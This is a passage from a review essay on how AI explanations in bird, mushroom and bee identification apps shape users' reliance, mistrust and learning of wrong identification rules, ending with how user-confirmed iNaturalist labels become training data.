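The small gaps show that people responded in much the same way to descriptions that fit the AI's label and descriptions that did not, so the gaps are not evidence that text is harmless. One incorrect description gave a Cerulean Warbler a grey head, which is hard to recognize as an error without a field guide. Morrison and colleagues also note that the descriptions were so short and simple that many could fit several species.

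Tone had no measurable effect either, but many participants cared about it, and 31 of the 136 wanted the wording to reflect how confident the AI was.

Every participant saw some kind of explanation, so the study cannot show whether explanations made people accept more wrong names than they would have without them. Participants also had no information about location or habitat, which experts normally use to tell similar birds apart.

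### Bird photos with and without explanations

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) included the missing comparison. Its 274 participants were online workers and people at a university, most of them psychology students. They did not need to know about birds because they had a reference photo of each species. As in the previous study, they named 12 birds, saw the AI's answers and could change their own. The AI was right about seven of the birds.

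One group saw only the AI's answer. The others also saw highlighted regions of the photo, two similar training photos, or similar photos with regions highlighted.

| Explanation | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Highlighted regions | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Similar photos | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Similar photos with highlighting | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

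People who saw similar photos followed the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Casolin and colleagues found no benefit from any of the explanations over showing the answer alone. The analysis was exploratory and individuals varied widely, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. Still, the result supports the suspicion that similar photos can persuade people without helping them judge whether the answer is right.

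The percentages are averages of each participant's own RAIR and RSR. Casolin and colleagues avoided pooling everyone's decisions because pooling gives more weight to people who start with more errors. In their illustration, one person always ignores correct advice and another always follows it. If each starts with one error, the pooled RAIR is 0.5. If the follower starts with two, it rises to 0.67, although neither person's willingness to follow advice has changed.

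Before seeing any advice, these participants identified about 60 percent of the birds, more than the experts in the other experiment. They also kept far more of their right answers when the AI was wrong. The photos and procedures differed, so the students and birders can't be compared fairly. But having a reference photo to check may have made it easier to resist wrong advice.

### Picking mushrooms with an app

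Experiments on mushroom picking gave more encouraging results. In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues asked 410 people to use a fictional app called Forestly, which analyzed photos of mushrooms that have dangerous or edible lookalikes. Participants decided whether each mushroom was edible and whether they would pick it for a stew.

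All participants saw a ranked list of possible species, each with a percentage and a note on whether it was edible. Some also saw a heatmap and, for each listed species, the training photo most similar to the new one. This group made more correct decisions than the others, and their trust better matched the app's reliability. A lesson on how the AI worked did not affect performance. Knowledge of mushrooms or AI made no difference either, but the researchers recruited from a broad public, so few participants may have been mushroom experts.

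The team repeated the experiment at an arts festival in Linz, Austria, where visitors hunted for model mushrooms in an artificial forest. According to *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, the team's account of the project, visitors again made better decisions with explanations (328 provided usable data), but some earlier findings on how much people said they trusted the app did not reappear. The evidence for better decisions is therefore stronger than the evidence for better-calibrated trust.

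Many visitors said they had mostly looked at the similar photos and found the heatmaps hard to understand. In a third experiment, with 501 people, *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) separately tested similar photos, heatmaps, and heatmaps combined with the names of visual features the AI had detected. Similar photos improved decisions the most, while heatmaps alone helped less than their popularity among researchers would suggest.

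Before the experiment, the team had sorted the explanations into those that seemed reassuring and those that raised concerns, such as a heatmap highlighting only the background. Explanations seemed to work best when they were reassuring about a right answer or raised concerns about a wrong one. This fits the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, in which an explanation is useful only if it is less convincing when the AI is wrong. But the researchers had chosen the mushrooms to include both kinds of explanation, so the experiment does not show how often an app's mistakes would come with an explanation that raises concerns.

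The mushroom results also measure something different from the bird results, because participants had to decide whether to pick a mushroom, not which species it was. If the AI misidentified one edible species as another, someone who accepted its answer would still have made the correct decision, but the same answer would have been a wrong label in a database.

### Matching one part of a bird with another

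Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, tried to make similar photos more useful by showing which parts the AI had compared. Their classifier first finds the 50 training photos that look most like the new one overall. It then divides the new photo into 49 squares and finds the corresponding square in each training photo, to compare a wing with a wing. It ranks the 50 photos by their five best-matching pairs of squares and chooses the most common species among the top 20.

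The user sees up to five photos of that species, with colored boxes marking the five pairs. This explanation is faithful because the classifier used those pairs to choose the name. However, it does not necessarily point out the marks that a birder would use, and some of the squares the classifier selected showed only background. When the researchers made the classifier compare standard body parts such as the beak and tail instead, it became slightly less accurate.

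The researchers tested the method on 355 people without special knowledge of birds, in groups of about 60. Participants saw several typical photos of the species the AI named, then decided whether the name was right for the new photo. The name was wrong half the time. The first three columns below come from the study or follow directly from its figures. The last column combines them to estimate what share of the names users accepted would be wrong if the classifiers made errors at their normal rate.

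| Shown with the name | Classifier accuracy | Wrong names accepted | Right names accepted | Share of accepted names that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85.8% | 58.8% | 89.9% | 9.8% |
| Similar photos | 85.5% | 66.8% | 96.3% | 10.6% |
| Similar photos with matched parts | 83.3% | 46.6% | 86.0% | 9.8% |

Ordinary similar photos made people accept more wrong names, while photos with matched parts made them accept fewer. In one case, both classifiers mistook a phoebe for an Olive-sided Flycatcher. All four people who saw ordinary similar photos accepted the name, and all three who saw the matched parts rejected it.

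The groups used different classifiers and so saw different photos and errors, which may account for part of the difference. A better comparison is between the matched-parts group and a group that saw the same explanations without the boxes. People who saw the boxes judged 69.7 percent of the names correctly, compared with 65.7 percent for those who didn't, so the boxes themselves seem to have helped.

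For a database, the benefit largely disappears, because the matched-parts classifier makes more errors and its users also reject more correct names. About 98 of every 1,000 accepted names would be wrong, the same as with no explanation. If the classifier were as accurate as the ordinary one, the figure would fall to about 82. These estimates assume that people would judge names the same way when only one in six or seven is wrong as they do when half are.

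The explanations also didn't help with photos of everyday objects and animals. People who saw no explanation judged 81.6 percent of the AI's names correctly, compared with 77.2 percent for people who saw a matched-parts explanation. Most people already know what a toaster looks like, so an explanation may add little.

### What people could check by looking

Similar photos helped mushroom pickers but misled people identifying birds. One likely reason is that Forestly showed a photo for every species on its list, so a person could compare the mushroom with several candidates. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, ordinary similar photos showed only the species the AI had named, and the software chose them for their resemblance to the new photo. If the AI mistakes a Marsh Wren for a House Wren, a photo of a similar-looking House Wren makes the wrong answer look right. None of these experiments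 tested this difference directly, so other differences between the tasks may also matter.

Matched parts also help by narrowing the comparison. A beginner may notice only that two birds are both small and brown. If boxes link the two heads, the beginner may notice that only one has a bold white eyebrow. A box that links a wing to a patch of leaves is also an obvious reason for doubt. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people rejected more names partly because of such irrelevant boxes and the greater variety of photos.

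In both cases, people could see evidence against the AI's answer without already knowing the species. A written description allows this only if it names a feature that the user can check in the photo and that the similar species lacks. "A House Wren, because it has no bold white eyebrow" meets both conditions, and anyone looking at the Marsh Wren could see that the explanation was false.

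## How explanations lead people to reject correct identifications

Checking an explanation against the photo can also lead users to reject a correct identification, for instance when the app cites a bird's white eyebrow but the photo is too blurred to show it.

An explanation can cause mistrust by giving a poor reason for a right answer, as in the XAI halo effect. It can also expose a real mistake and so lead the user to doubt later answers that are right. Correcting the system may also cause mistrust, because people who fix its mistakes pay more attention to them.

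### Mistrust and justified doubt

Rejecting an app's answer is often the right thing to do. Suppose an app names 1,000 birds and gets 800 right, and its users respond as follows:

| | User accepts the name | User rejects the name |
|---|---|---|
| App right (800) | 700 (appropriate reliance) | 100 (underreliance) |
| App wrong (200) | 120 (overreliance) | 80 (appropriate rejection) |

About 15 percent of the accepted names are wrong (120 of 820). If explanations make users more suspicious of every name, and they reject another 100, about 85 of those will be correct, because most of the names they had been accepting were correct. They will then accept 615 correct names and 105 wrong ones, so about 15 percent of the accepted names will still be wrong.

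If the explanations instead show users where the app has gone wrong, 80 of the 100 extra names they reject might be wrong. Users would then accept 680 right names and 40 wrong ones, so under 6 percent of the accepted names would be wrong.

Doubt is justified when it is based on something that makes an error more likely. A birder who knows that an app often misidentifies wrens can reasonably doubt its identification of one, even if it turns out to be right, so rejecting one correct answer is not proof of mistrust. *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* describes the aim as helping users notice errors and sense when to expect them.

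Few explanations seem to help people both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compares how often people accepted right and wrong answers with different explanations. Only one kind improved both rates compared with showing people the AI's solution alone.

### A poor reason for a right answer

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) tested the effect of meaningless explanations. Participants sorted 15 tweets into offensive and inoffensive, then sorted them again with a classifier's labels beside them. Some also saw four highlighted words in each tweet, either the words that had most influenced the classifier or words picked at random.

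With a classifier that was right 76 percent of the time, random highlights lowered the average score on a trust questionnaire from 2.6 to 2.2, while faithful highlights left it unchanged. Random highlights also seemed to make people worse at using correct advice. When the classifier was right and they had been wrong, they switched to its label 19 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for people who saw no highlights. People shown random highlights were no better at resisting wrong advice, although they more often abandoned a wrong label that the classifier had also chosen. Papenmeier and colleagues caution that the results on behavior varied widely.

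Faithful explanations can lower trust too. When the classifier was right 97 percent of the time, people reported less trust if they saw highlights of either kind. The researchers suggest that people expect an algorithm to reason as they do and are disappointed when it relies on statistical associations between words.

Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found a similar effect in a task where anyone could see whether the answer was right. Sixty students reviewed pictures that a simulated classifier had labeled as cats or dogs. Some students saw highlights that were meant to explain the labels but marked mostly background or nondescript patches of fur. They gave lower estimates of the classifier's accuracy than students who saw no highlights, whether it was right 70 or 95 percent of the time. They did this even though they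 had just seen it label 40 pictures, which was better evidence of its accuracy than the highlights were.

The students didn't need the classifier's help, so the experiment can't show whether they would have rejected its correct answers. The bird experiment by Morrison and colleagues comes closer to showing this. When the AI was right but the example photos didn't match its answer, non-experts missed more chances to correct their own mistakes.

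A contradiction within an explanation seems a better reason for doubt. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with factual questions, 19 participants said they had disagreed with the AI when its response contradicted itself. But none of the right answers came with a contradictory explanation, so nobody knows whether they would have rejected right answers for the same reason.

### Bad heatmaps that made little difference

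Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, found much less sign that people hold bad reasons against an AI. They asked 1,058 people to guess ages from photos of faces. Most participants saw a model's guess first, and some also saw one of three kinds of heatmap:

- heatmaps from the model itself, which mostly highlighted the eyes and lines on the face
- heatmaps from a second model, trained on photos in which the brightness of the background gave away the person's age, which often highlighted the background as well as the face
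- random blobs near the edge of the photo

The guesses always came from the same model, so only the quality of the explanation differed. Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the model's. Neither kind of faulty heatmap significantly lowered trust, even when the model's guess was poor. People rated the random blobs 4.7 out of 7 for how understandable and reasonable they were as explanations, compared with 5.4 for the real heatmaps.

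Some participants noticed the problem. One wrote that the AI did a poor job of recognizing faces, but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". The study is therefore evidence against the idea that users notice bad reasons and reject the answers that come with them. But it doesn't rule out a moderate effect, because each group had only about 83 people and the results are compatible with random heatmaps moving people's guesses up to 1.5 years further from the model's.

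The results may differ because some people needed the AI more than others. The students could recognize a dog without help. People guessing ages alone were off by 10 years on average, compared with 8.5 for the model, so they had good reason to use its guess whatever the heatmap showed. A beginner trying to identify a wren has a similar reason to rely on the AI.

Users may also barely look at the reason an AI gives. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would drop out, then showed them an AI's prediction and let them change their answer. In one case, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in the AI's explanation. Of the participants who saw this explanation, 87 percent did not follow the instruction.

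The AI's answer had matched everyone's first answer in that case, which probably matters. Across the study, people spent a little over half as long on their second decision when the AI's answer matched theirs as when it didn't. A poor explanation may therefore be most harmful when the AI's answer differs from the user's, which is also when a correct answer could fix a mistake.

### Doubting later answers after a mistake

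In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in a paper on how people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) defines it as a tendency to distrust or reject an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm has proved better than human judgment. According to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), one possible cause is that people want perfect predictions and have little tolerance for errors.

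An explanation could lead users to reject correct identifications by exposing a mistake they would otherwise have missed. For example, if a heatmap highlights a fence instead of the bird, a birder may rightly reject "House Wren" but then also reject the app's next few answers, even though they are correct.

Experiments support only part of this account. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) had 218 people evaluate six job applicants with the help of an AI's suitability scores, three of which were accurate and three 40 percent too low. People trusted the AI less after inaccurate scores, apparently because these violated their expectations. But explanations didn't help them recognize the inaccurate scores. People who saw explanations stayed closer to those scores, and explanations made little difference when the scores were accurate.

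*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) tested a classifier with error rates of 3, 30 and 60 percent and found that people's trust also depended on the error rate. Showing people similar examples as explanations did not change their overall trust, but it made individual mistakes seem more correct. In both experiments, the explanations made errors easier to accept. An explanation would have to make errors harder to accept before it could cause the kind of aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues described.

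People often reject correct advice from an AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that members of the public did so 45.1 percent of the time, and cadets at the US military academy at West Point 44.4 percent of the time. The researchers counted every such rejection as algorithm aversion, but some people may have been confident in their own answer. The figures therefore don't show how many had lost trust after seeing a mistake.

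### Correcting the system

Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its output, even slightly. This suggests that a bird app could gain trust by letting users correct it. However, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found that asking users for feedback reduced their trust, in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*.

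Their 153 participants checked 90 photos in which a simulated system had drawn boxes around faces. Everyone said whether the system was right. About half also had to delete wrong boxes and draw missing ones, and the researchers told them the system would learn from these corrections. In fact, the researchers had fixed the results in advance so that, over three rounds, accuracy either rose from 70 to 90 percent, stayed at 80 percent, or fell from 90 to 70 percent.

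People who corrected the system trusted it less and thought it less accurate, even when it had improved. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that these people remembered the errors better because they had spent more time on them. Correcting the system had a modest effect, accounting for about 5 percent of the variation in trust.

Only the people who made corrections believed the system was learning from them, so either making corrections or holding that belief could have lowered their trust. The same researchers separated the two factors in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026). They kept two groups from the first study and added two more, for 107 people in all, and held accuracy at 80 percent.

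Believing that the system was learning made no difference. People who made corrections took a more negative view of how the system had changed over time, but they did not trust it significantly less or estimate its accuracy to be significantly lower, though the difference in accuracy estimates was close to statistical significance. Yet according to the paper's abstract, corrections lowered both. The experiment's tests support this claim less strongly than the 2020 study did, and the experiment isn't an independent check because it reuses some of that study's participants.

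Two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a classifier that labeled textbook passages as history or computer science and listed the five words that had influenced it most. Some participants could change the list to the words they considered most relevant, and doing so did not lower their trust. Every group thought the classifier was becoming more accurate, although its accuracy stayed at 80 percent. In the face experiment, people thought the system was getting worse.

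Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to subjectivity. Whether a box contains a face is factual, so redrawing it corrects an error. People can reasonably disagree about which words matter most, so choosing them may feel more like teaching the system to think as they do. But the researchers did not vary subjectivity within a single task. The text classifier, unlike the face detector, also showed reasons for its answers, which could account for the difference.

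Correcting a bird's name is more like redrawing a box, because the name is either right or wrong. But birders can usually choose whether to correct an app, while the participants had no choice. Correcting mistakes may be less irritating when it is voluntary.

### Trusting Merlin but doubting a result

The Merlin users in *Humans, AI, and Context* generally trusted the app. Most thought it was right nine or ten times out of ten, and many mentioned the Cornell Lab's reputation. P14 had disbelieved one or two identifications but still said of the app, "I trust it."

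The participants did not trust every result. P1 was more skeptical when the bird was a female sparrow or warbler, which can be hard even for an ornithologist to identify. P6 was willing to believe the app about common birds but not about very rare ones. P10 compared the bill and other field marks with Merlin's reference photos, and P4 sometimes contacted local birders whose names appeared on eBird checklists. Most of this doubt is justified because it depends on how likely the app is to be wrong about a particular bird.

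Users need some knowledge of birds to doubt in this way. P11, a beginner, said Merlin had been perfect as far as they knew, but that they didn't know enough to recognize a mistake. The interviews record what people said they did, so they can't show how often the experienced birders rejected a correct identification.

### What mistrust costs a database

Four participants disregarded names they could not verify. P18 never added a bird to a personal list based on Merlin's sound identification alone. This keeps correct identifications out of the records as well as errors. If Merlin were right about 90 percent of the birds P18 couldn't confirm, P18 would discard nine correct names for every wrong one. The losses would also differ between species. A rule like P6's would exclude some genuine sightings of rare birds, which are already the hardest to collect.

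Users who reject a correct name may also replace it with a wrong one. In the earlier example, general suspicion increased the number of correct names that users rejected from 100 to 185. If they entered a wrong guess in a fifth of those cases, they would create 37 wrong labels instead of 20. Those 17 additional errors would outnumber the 15 wrong names from the app that users rejected because of their suspicion, so the database would lose 85 more correct names and still contain slightly more errors (leaving aside what users entered in place of the app's wrong names).

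Some people may stop contributing. Honeycutt and colleagues cite earlier research in which users became frustrated when they could not see that their feedback had changed anything. P18 and P19 both wanted their Merlin data to be useful to science or to the app, so they might have less reason to share it if they lost faith in the app. Some iNaturalist users already distrust AI-generated text. Experienced naturalists would be the hardest to replace. When one leaves, the database loses their future sightings and the corrections they would have made to other people's.

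## What people learn from wrong explanations

A user who enters "House Wren" for a photo of a Marsh Wren has made one mistake, but if they also conclude that House Wrens have a white eyebrow, they will apply that wrong rule when they identify birds without the app. P20 feared that learners would build up wrong knowledge in this way.

Learning a wrong rule can add more errors to the data than accepting a single wrong name. Suppose 100 beginners accept the wrong name and each record one wren, adding 100 wrong labels. If 20 of them also learn the wrong rule, and each later records ten Marsh Wrens without using the app, they add another 200. Reviewers could correct the first 100 records without changing what those 20 people believe.

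A convincing explanation can teach something wrong even when it is true. Suppose an AI labels a photo of a Marsh Wren "House Wren" and describes the bird as "a small brown wren with a short, raised tail". The description is true of House Wrens, but a beginner may remember the bird in the photo as one. If the explanation also cites the white eyebrow as a reason for "House Wren", the explanation itself is wrong too. To find out whether either kind of error lasts, researchers have to test people on new examples without the AI.

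### Why false beliefs can outlast corrections

False information often continues to influence people's reasoning after someone has corrected it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) review the research and conclude that even detailed corrections rarely remove the effect completely. Corrections work better when they offer another explanation in place of the false one. For example, telling a beginner "that was a Marsh Wren, as you can tell from the white eyebrow" gives them a replacement for the wrong identification, which "that wasn't a House Wren" does not.

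Repetition adds to the problem, because people tend to find a statement more accurate after seeing it several times, even if they know the subject well. An app that makes the same mistake about wrens every spring, and gives the same reason for its answer, would provide this repetition.

Most of this research is about rumors, news and factual claims. Learning to identify a bird also means remembering what it looks like, so the effect could be stronger or weaker for birds.

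### Repeating an AI's errors without the AI

People can pick up an AI's errors even if it gives no reasons. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained 2,500 dark or light cells. Half the participants learned that a sample was diseased if most of its cells were dark, and the other half learned the reverse. Everyone practiced until they could apply their rule.

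In the first experiment, 169 students each classified 60 samples, and about half of the students had advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right for 50 samples and wrong for all ten that had a particular 40/60 mix of colors. Students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of those ten samples, compared with 0.7 for students working alone. In the second experiment, with 199 people, those who had used the AI then classified 25 samples without it and made the same kind of error.

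*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) describes a later experiment in which 86 medical students did a similar task. Those who had used the AI also reproduced its error and extended it to other cases. According to the paper, the error can be described as a shifted threshold. Someone who learns the simple but wrong rule that a sample is diseased when 40 percent of its cells are dark, instead of more than half, will make the AI's mistakes on new samples.

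Bird classifiers also tend to confuse particular species, so their users may see the same error repeatedly. But the tissue experiments didn't include explanations, so they can't show whether convincing ones would have led people to adopt more of the errors.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three further experiments, in which people adopted fewer errors if they knew the AI could be wrong. Telling them it was wrong 20 percent of the time worked better than telling them it was right 80 percent of the time. But even with a warning, people who used the AI made more errors than people who worked alone.

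### Right labels with wrong reasons

*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested what people learn from incorrect explanations. In the study, 160 people classified photos of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They first read an accurate description of each style, then classified six buildings without help, 12 with help and a final six without help. The kind of help differed across four groups of 40.

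OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the explanations. The AI always named the correct style, but the incorrect explanations described features of a different one. The researchers made sure that people could not tell that these explanations were wrong just by looking at the photo.

| Help with the 12 buildings | Accuracy with help | Unaided accuracy afterwards | Change from first six buildings | Reasoning score |
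|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.83% | 51.25% | −2.9 points | 57.20% |
| Labels only | 87.92% | 65.42% | +13.8 points | 62.38% |
| Labels and correct explanations | 92.50% | 72.50% | +13.7 points | 60.00% |
| Labels and incorrect explanations | 86.04% | 63.33% | +11.2 points | 54.58% |

People who had read correct explanations later scored 9 points higher, about half a building out of six, than people who had read incorrect ones. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .085 after correction for multiple comparisons). Judging by how much scores varied, the researchers would have needed about 100 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap this size.

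The gap also probably overstates the effect of the explanations. Subtracting each group's improvement from its final score shows that the group with correct explanations was almost 7 points ahead before it received any help, while the two groups' improvements differed by only 2.5 points.

Spitzer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task alone, citing the large drop in accuracy once the AI was gone. But the group that saw only labels had almost the same drop, and anyone who had been copying correct labels was likely to do worse without them. People who had read incorrect explanations still scored 12 points higher than those who had received no help, so the correct labels seem to have taught them something despite the explanations.

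The reasoning scores are better evidence of harm. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model graded the descriptions for accuracy. Its grades agreed well with those of two human raters. People who had read incorrect explanations scored almost 8 points lower than people who had seen only labels, a significant difference (corrected p = .046). They did not score significantly lower than the group with correct explanations (p = .104) or the group without help (p = .241). Correct explanations did not raise scores above those of the labels-only group.

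Someone may therefore learn to recognize a building or a bird while coming away with a worse understanding of which features identify it. A birder might identify Marsh Wrens correctly but teach a friend to look for the wrong mark.

Because the labels were right, the experiment did not test explanations of misidentifications. Participants could also reopen the accurate descriptions while they had the AI's help, which may have protected them from the incorrect explanations. The session took about 15 minutes, so the experiment did not test whether wrong ideas would have lasted until the next day.

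### Better with the AI, but not afterwards

In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) asked 1,200 online workers to identify wild bees in iNaturalist photos as one of three similar species. Participants identified ten bees alone, ten with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong, and ten more alone. They formed six groups of 200. Two groups saw the AI's label, either by itself or with its confidence. The other four also saw an explanation, which showed either relevant visual features or similar training photos.

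Accuracy rose in every group while people had the AI, but adding explanations to the label did not noticeably raise it further. When the AI was gone, accuracy returned to about its starting level. Nobody told participants the right answers, and ten photos may have been too few to learn from.

The explanations did affect how often people agreed with the AI's wrong labels:

| Shown with the AI's label | Agreement with wrong labels |
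|---|---|
| Nothing else | 47.3% |
| Confidence | 52.3% |
| Confidence and visual features (two methods) | 45.3% and 47.7% |
| Confidence and similar photos (two methods) | 63.0% and 69.1% |

As in the bird experiment by Casolin and colleagues, seeing similar photos led people to accept more wrong names. But these people were not noticeably less accurate afterwards, which is some evidence that accepting a wrong name and learning a wrong rule are separate effects.

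It isn't strong evidence, because overall accuracy can hide a specific confusion. Someone might have learned to mistake one kind of bee for another while getting better at recognizing the third. Chiaburu and colleagues also planned to exclude anyone who got fewer than three of the ten bees right in any round. Guessing would give an average of 3.3, so this cutoff could have removed some of the people who had learned a wrong rule.

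Rani and colleagues followed 67 people for longer, in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged alone whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which argued for the right answer, and afterwards judged new items alone.

The conversations raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points, but the benefit did not carry over to new items. Unaided accuracy just after the conversations was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, entirely because participants got worse at recognizing fake items. Accuracy at the start of each session, before participants had used the chatbot, fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, which was not statistically significant. People may therefore have become more tired or more dependent on the chatbot during each session, then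 mostly recovered before the next.

Every participant used the chatbot, so the study can't show whether it caused the decline. False rules are an unlikely cause, because the researchers had removed in advance the six items that the AI misjudged. Some participants felt they had learned a lot. The researchers classed 18 of the 67 as skeptics who came to believe that the AI was teaching them.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) compared people who worked on 12 fraction problems with AI help to people who worked without it. Both groups were then given three more problems to do alone. Those who had used AI solved fewer of these and skipped more. However, the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12. Weak students could meet that threshold by using the AI, so the AI group may have contained more of them.

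### When an assistant's errors might help people learn

People could also learn more from an AI that makes mistakes than from one that is always right. In *Verification Learning Theory*, Trattner (2026) argues that people learn by checking evidence themselves, and that they check more when they doubt the assistant.

The theory covers practice in which a person judges whether some evidence supports a claim, with an assistant's verdict to help, and then reads a correct explanation from another source. For example, the claim might be that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, and the evidence might be a trial on trained athletes. The explanation would say that a finding may not hold for people unlike those in the trial. According to the theory, someone who had already considered this rule would remember it better than someone who had copied the verdict. This would be so even if the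 first person had reached the wrong answer, because the explanation would correct it.

How often people check depends on how reliable they think the assistant is. Trattner models this as an average of what they have heard and what they have seen:

perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + number of right verdicts seen) ÷ (κ + number of verdicts seen)

Here κ (kappa) is the number of verdicts the statement counts for in the person's estimate of reliability. Suppose someone hears that an assistant is right 80 percent of the time, and κ is 10, so the statement counts as 8 right verdicts out of 10. If the assistant's next 20 verdicts are all right, perceived reliability rises to 93 percent (28/30), and the person checks less. If four of the 20 are wrong, it stays at 80 percent (24/30), and the person keeps checking.

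In Trattner's simulations, which involved no real people, users checked 16 percent of claims with an assistant that was always right and described that way, and 57 percent with one that made mistakes. Ninety days later, those who had used the assistant that made mistakes judged new claims more accurately by a median of 3.6 percentage points. These figures follow from the theory's assumptions.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports a partly similar result. In an experiment, 300 people practiced judging how likely white blood cells were to be cancerous, and some saw probabilities from an AI that was often too cautious. Seeing these made people's own probabilities match the facts better, though an overcautious probability is a much milder fault than a wrong name.

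The theory is not very reassuring about bird apps as people normally use them. Someone who photographs a wren on a walk rarely gets a correct explanation afterwards. Vicente and Matute's participants saw ten wrong recommendations without correction and adopted the error. A beginner who doubts an answer may also be unable to check it. Trattner accepts that novices may gain little from an assistant's errors unless someone explains them.

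The order in which people see an AI's recommendation and its explanation may also matter. Trattner cites experiments from 2022 in which Gajos and Mamykina asked people to judge the nutrients in meals. People learned from the AI's explanations when it made no recommendation. If they made a decision and then saw both a recommendation and an explanation, they learned no more than people who were only told whether they were right.

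### Explaining mistakes to bumblebee recorders

The best evidence that explanations can correct misidentifications comes from BeeWatch, a British project in which volunteers photograph bumblebees and try to identify the species, and experts check every record. *Evaluating the ability of citizen scientists to identify bumblebee (Bombus) species* reports that 3,427 people submitted 11,509 records between September 2011 and September 2015.

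Software then sends the volunteer a message. If someone has mistaken an early bumblebee for a buff-tailed bumblebee, the message gives the right name, lists the body parts that look alike in both species, and describes those that differ. In *The role of automated feedback in training and retaining biological recorders*, van der Wal, Sharma and colleagues (2016) tested whether these messages taught people more than the right name alone.

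In the first experiment, 48 biology students who had never identified bumblebees tried to name the species in 20 photos in one session. After each answer, 21 of them saw only the right name, while 27 also saw an explanation. By the end, those who saw explanations were almost 20 percentage points more accurate. One species, the white-tailed bumblebee, remained difficult even though it appeared several times.

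The second experiment lasted five weeks, with ten photos a week. Students who saw explanations improved and finished 12 points ahead of those who saw only the right names, who did not improve. The difference in the groups' rates of improvement fell just short of significance (p = .07). In the names-only group, 72 percent of students dropped out, compared with 58 percent in the explanation group, which would leave only about 10 and 16 people who completed the trial. Van der Wal and colleagues found no sign that weaker students were more likely to leave.

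These results fit research on false beliefs, in which corrections work better when they replace the wrong explanation with a right one. The messages also include the species the volunteer chose and how it differs from the correct one, unlike a general description of an early bumblebee.

BeeWatch's software could generate these messages only because an expert had already supplied the right name. An app that has misidentified a bird as a House Wren doesn't have the right name, so its explanation would support the wrong one. The students had also made their mistakes themselves. People might find it harder to give up a mistake that an AI had justified to them, but these experiments can't show whether they do.

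### The missing experiment

To test P20's fear, researchers would have to give people a wrong name with a convincing reason, then test them later without the AI. None of these experiments did all of this:

| Experiment | Did the AI give wrong names or labels? | Did people see reasons? | When was the unaided test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute | Yes | No | Same session |
| Spitzer and colleagues | No | Yes | Same session |
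| Chiaburu and colleagues | Sometimes | Yes, in four of six groups | Same session |
| Rani and colleagues | No, as far as the researchers could ensure | Yes | Same session and two weeks later |
| van der Wal and colleagues | No AI names | Yes, for the right name | Same session, or about a week later |

The bee experiment by Chiaburu and colleagues comes closest, but the researchers did not report whether people repeated the particular errors they had accepted.

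A suitable experiment could use the two wrens. Beginners would practice on photos with an app that mislabeled some Marsh Wrens as House Wrens. One group would see only the names, a second would also see a convincing reason for each, and a third would practice without the app. A month later, everyone would identify the birds in new photos without the app. The researchers would count how often each group called a Marsh Wren a House Wren, since overall accuracy could hide this error.

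If people who had seen reasons made the error more often than people who had seen only names, P20 would be right about explanations. If both groups made it equally often, and more often than people who had practiced alone, the wrong name alone would be causing the error. The researchers could also correct some participants after the practice session, giving half of them only the right name and half a BeeWatch-style comparison of the two wrens. The later test would show whether a good explanation can undo the effect of a bad one.

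## How user-confirmed identifications become training data

A photo of a Marsh Wren that someone has recorded as a House Wren can mislead the next model only if nobody corrects the name in time. iNaturalist has published enough of its rules for us to follow such a photo from the first suggestion to the next model:

| Step | How an error can enter | How someone can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The model suggests names | The right species is missing from the model or closely resembles another | The observer sees that none of the names fits |
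| The observer picks a name | They choose a plausible species without checking | They stop at a broader group, such as the wren family |
| Another user agrees | They trust the observer or rely on the same suggestion | Someone who knows wrens disagrees |
| The record becomes "Research Grade" | Many volunteers stop looking at it | A specialist reviews old records |
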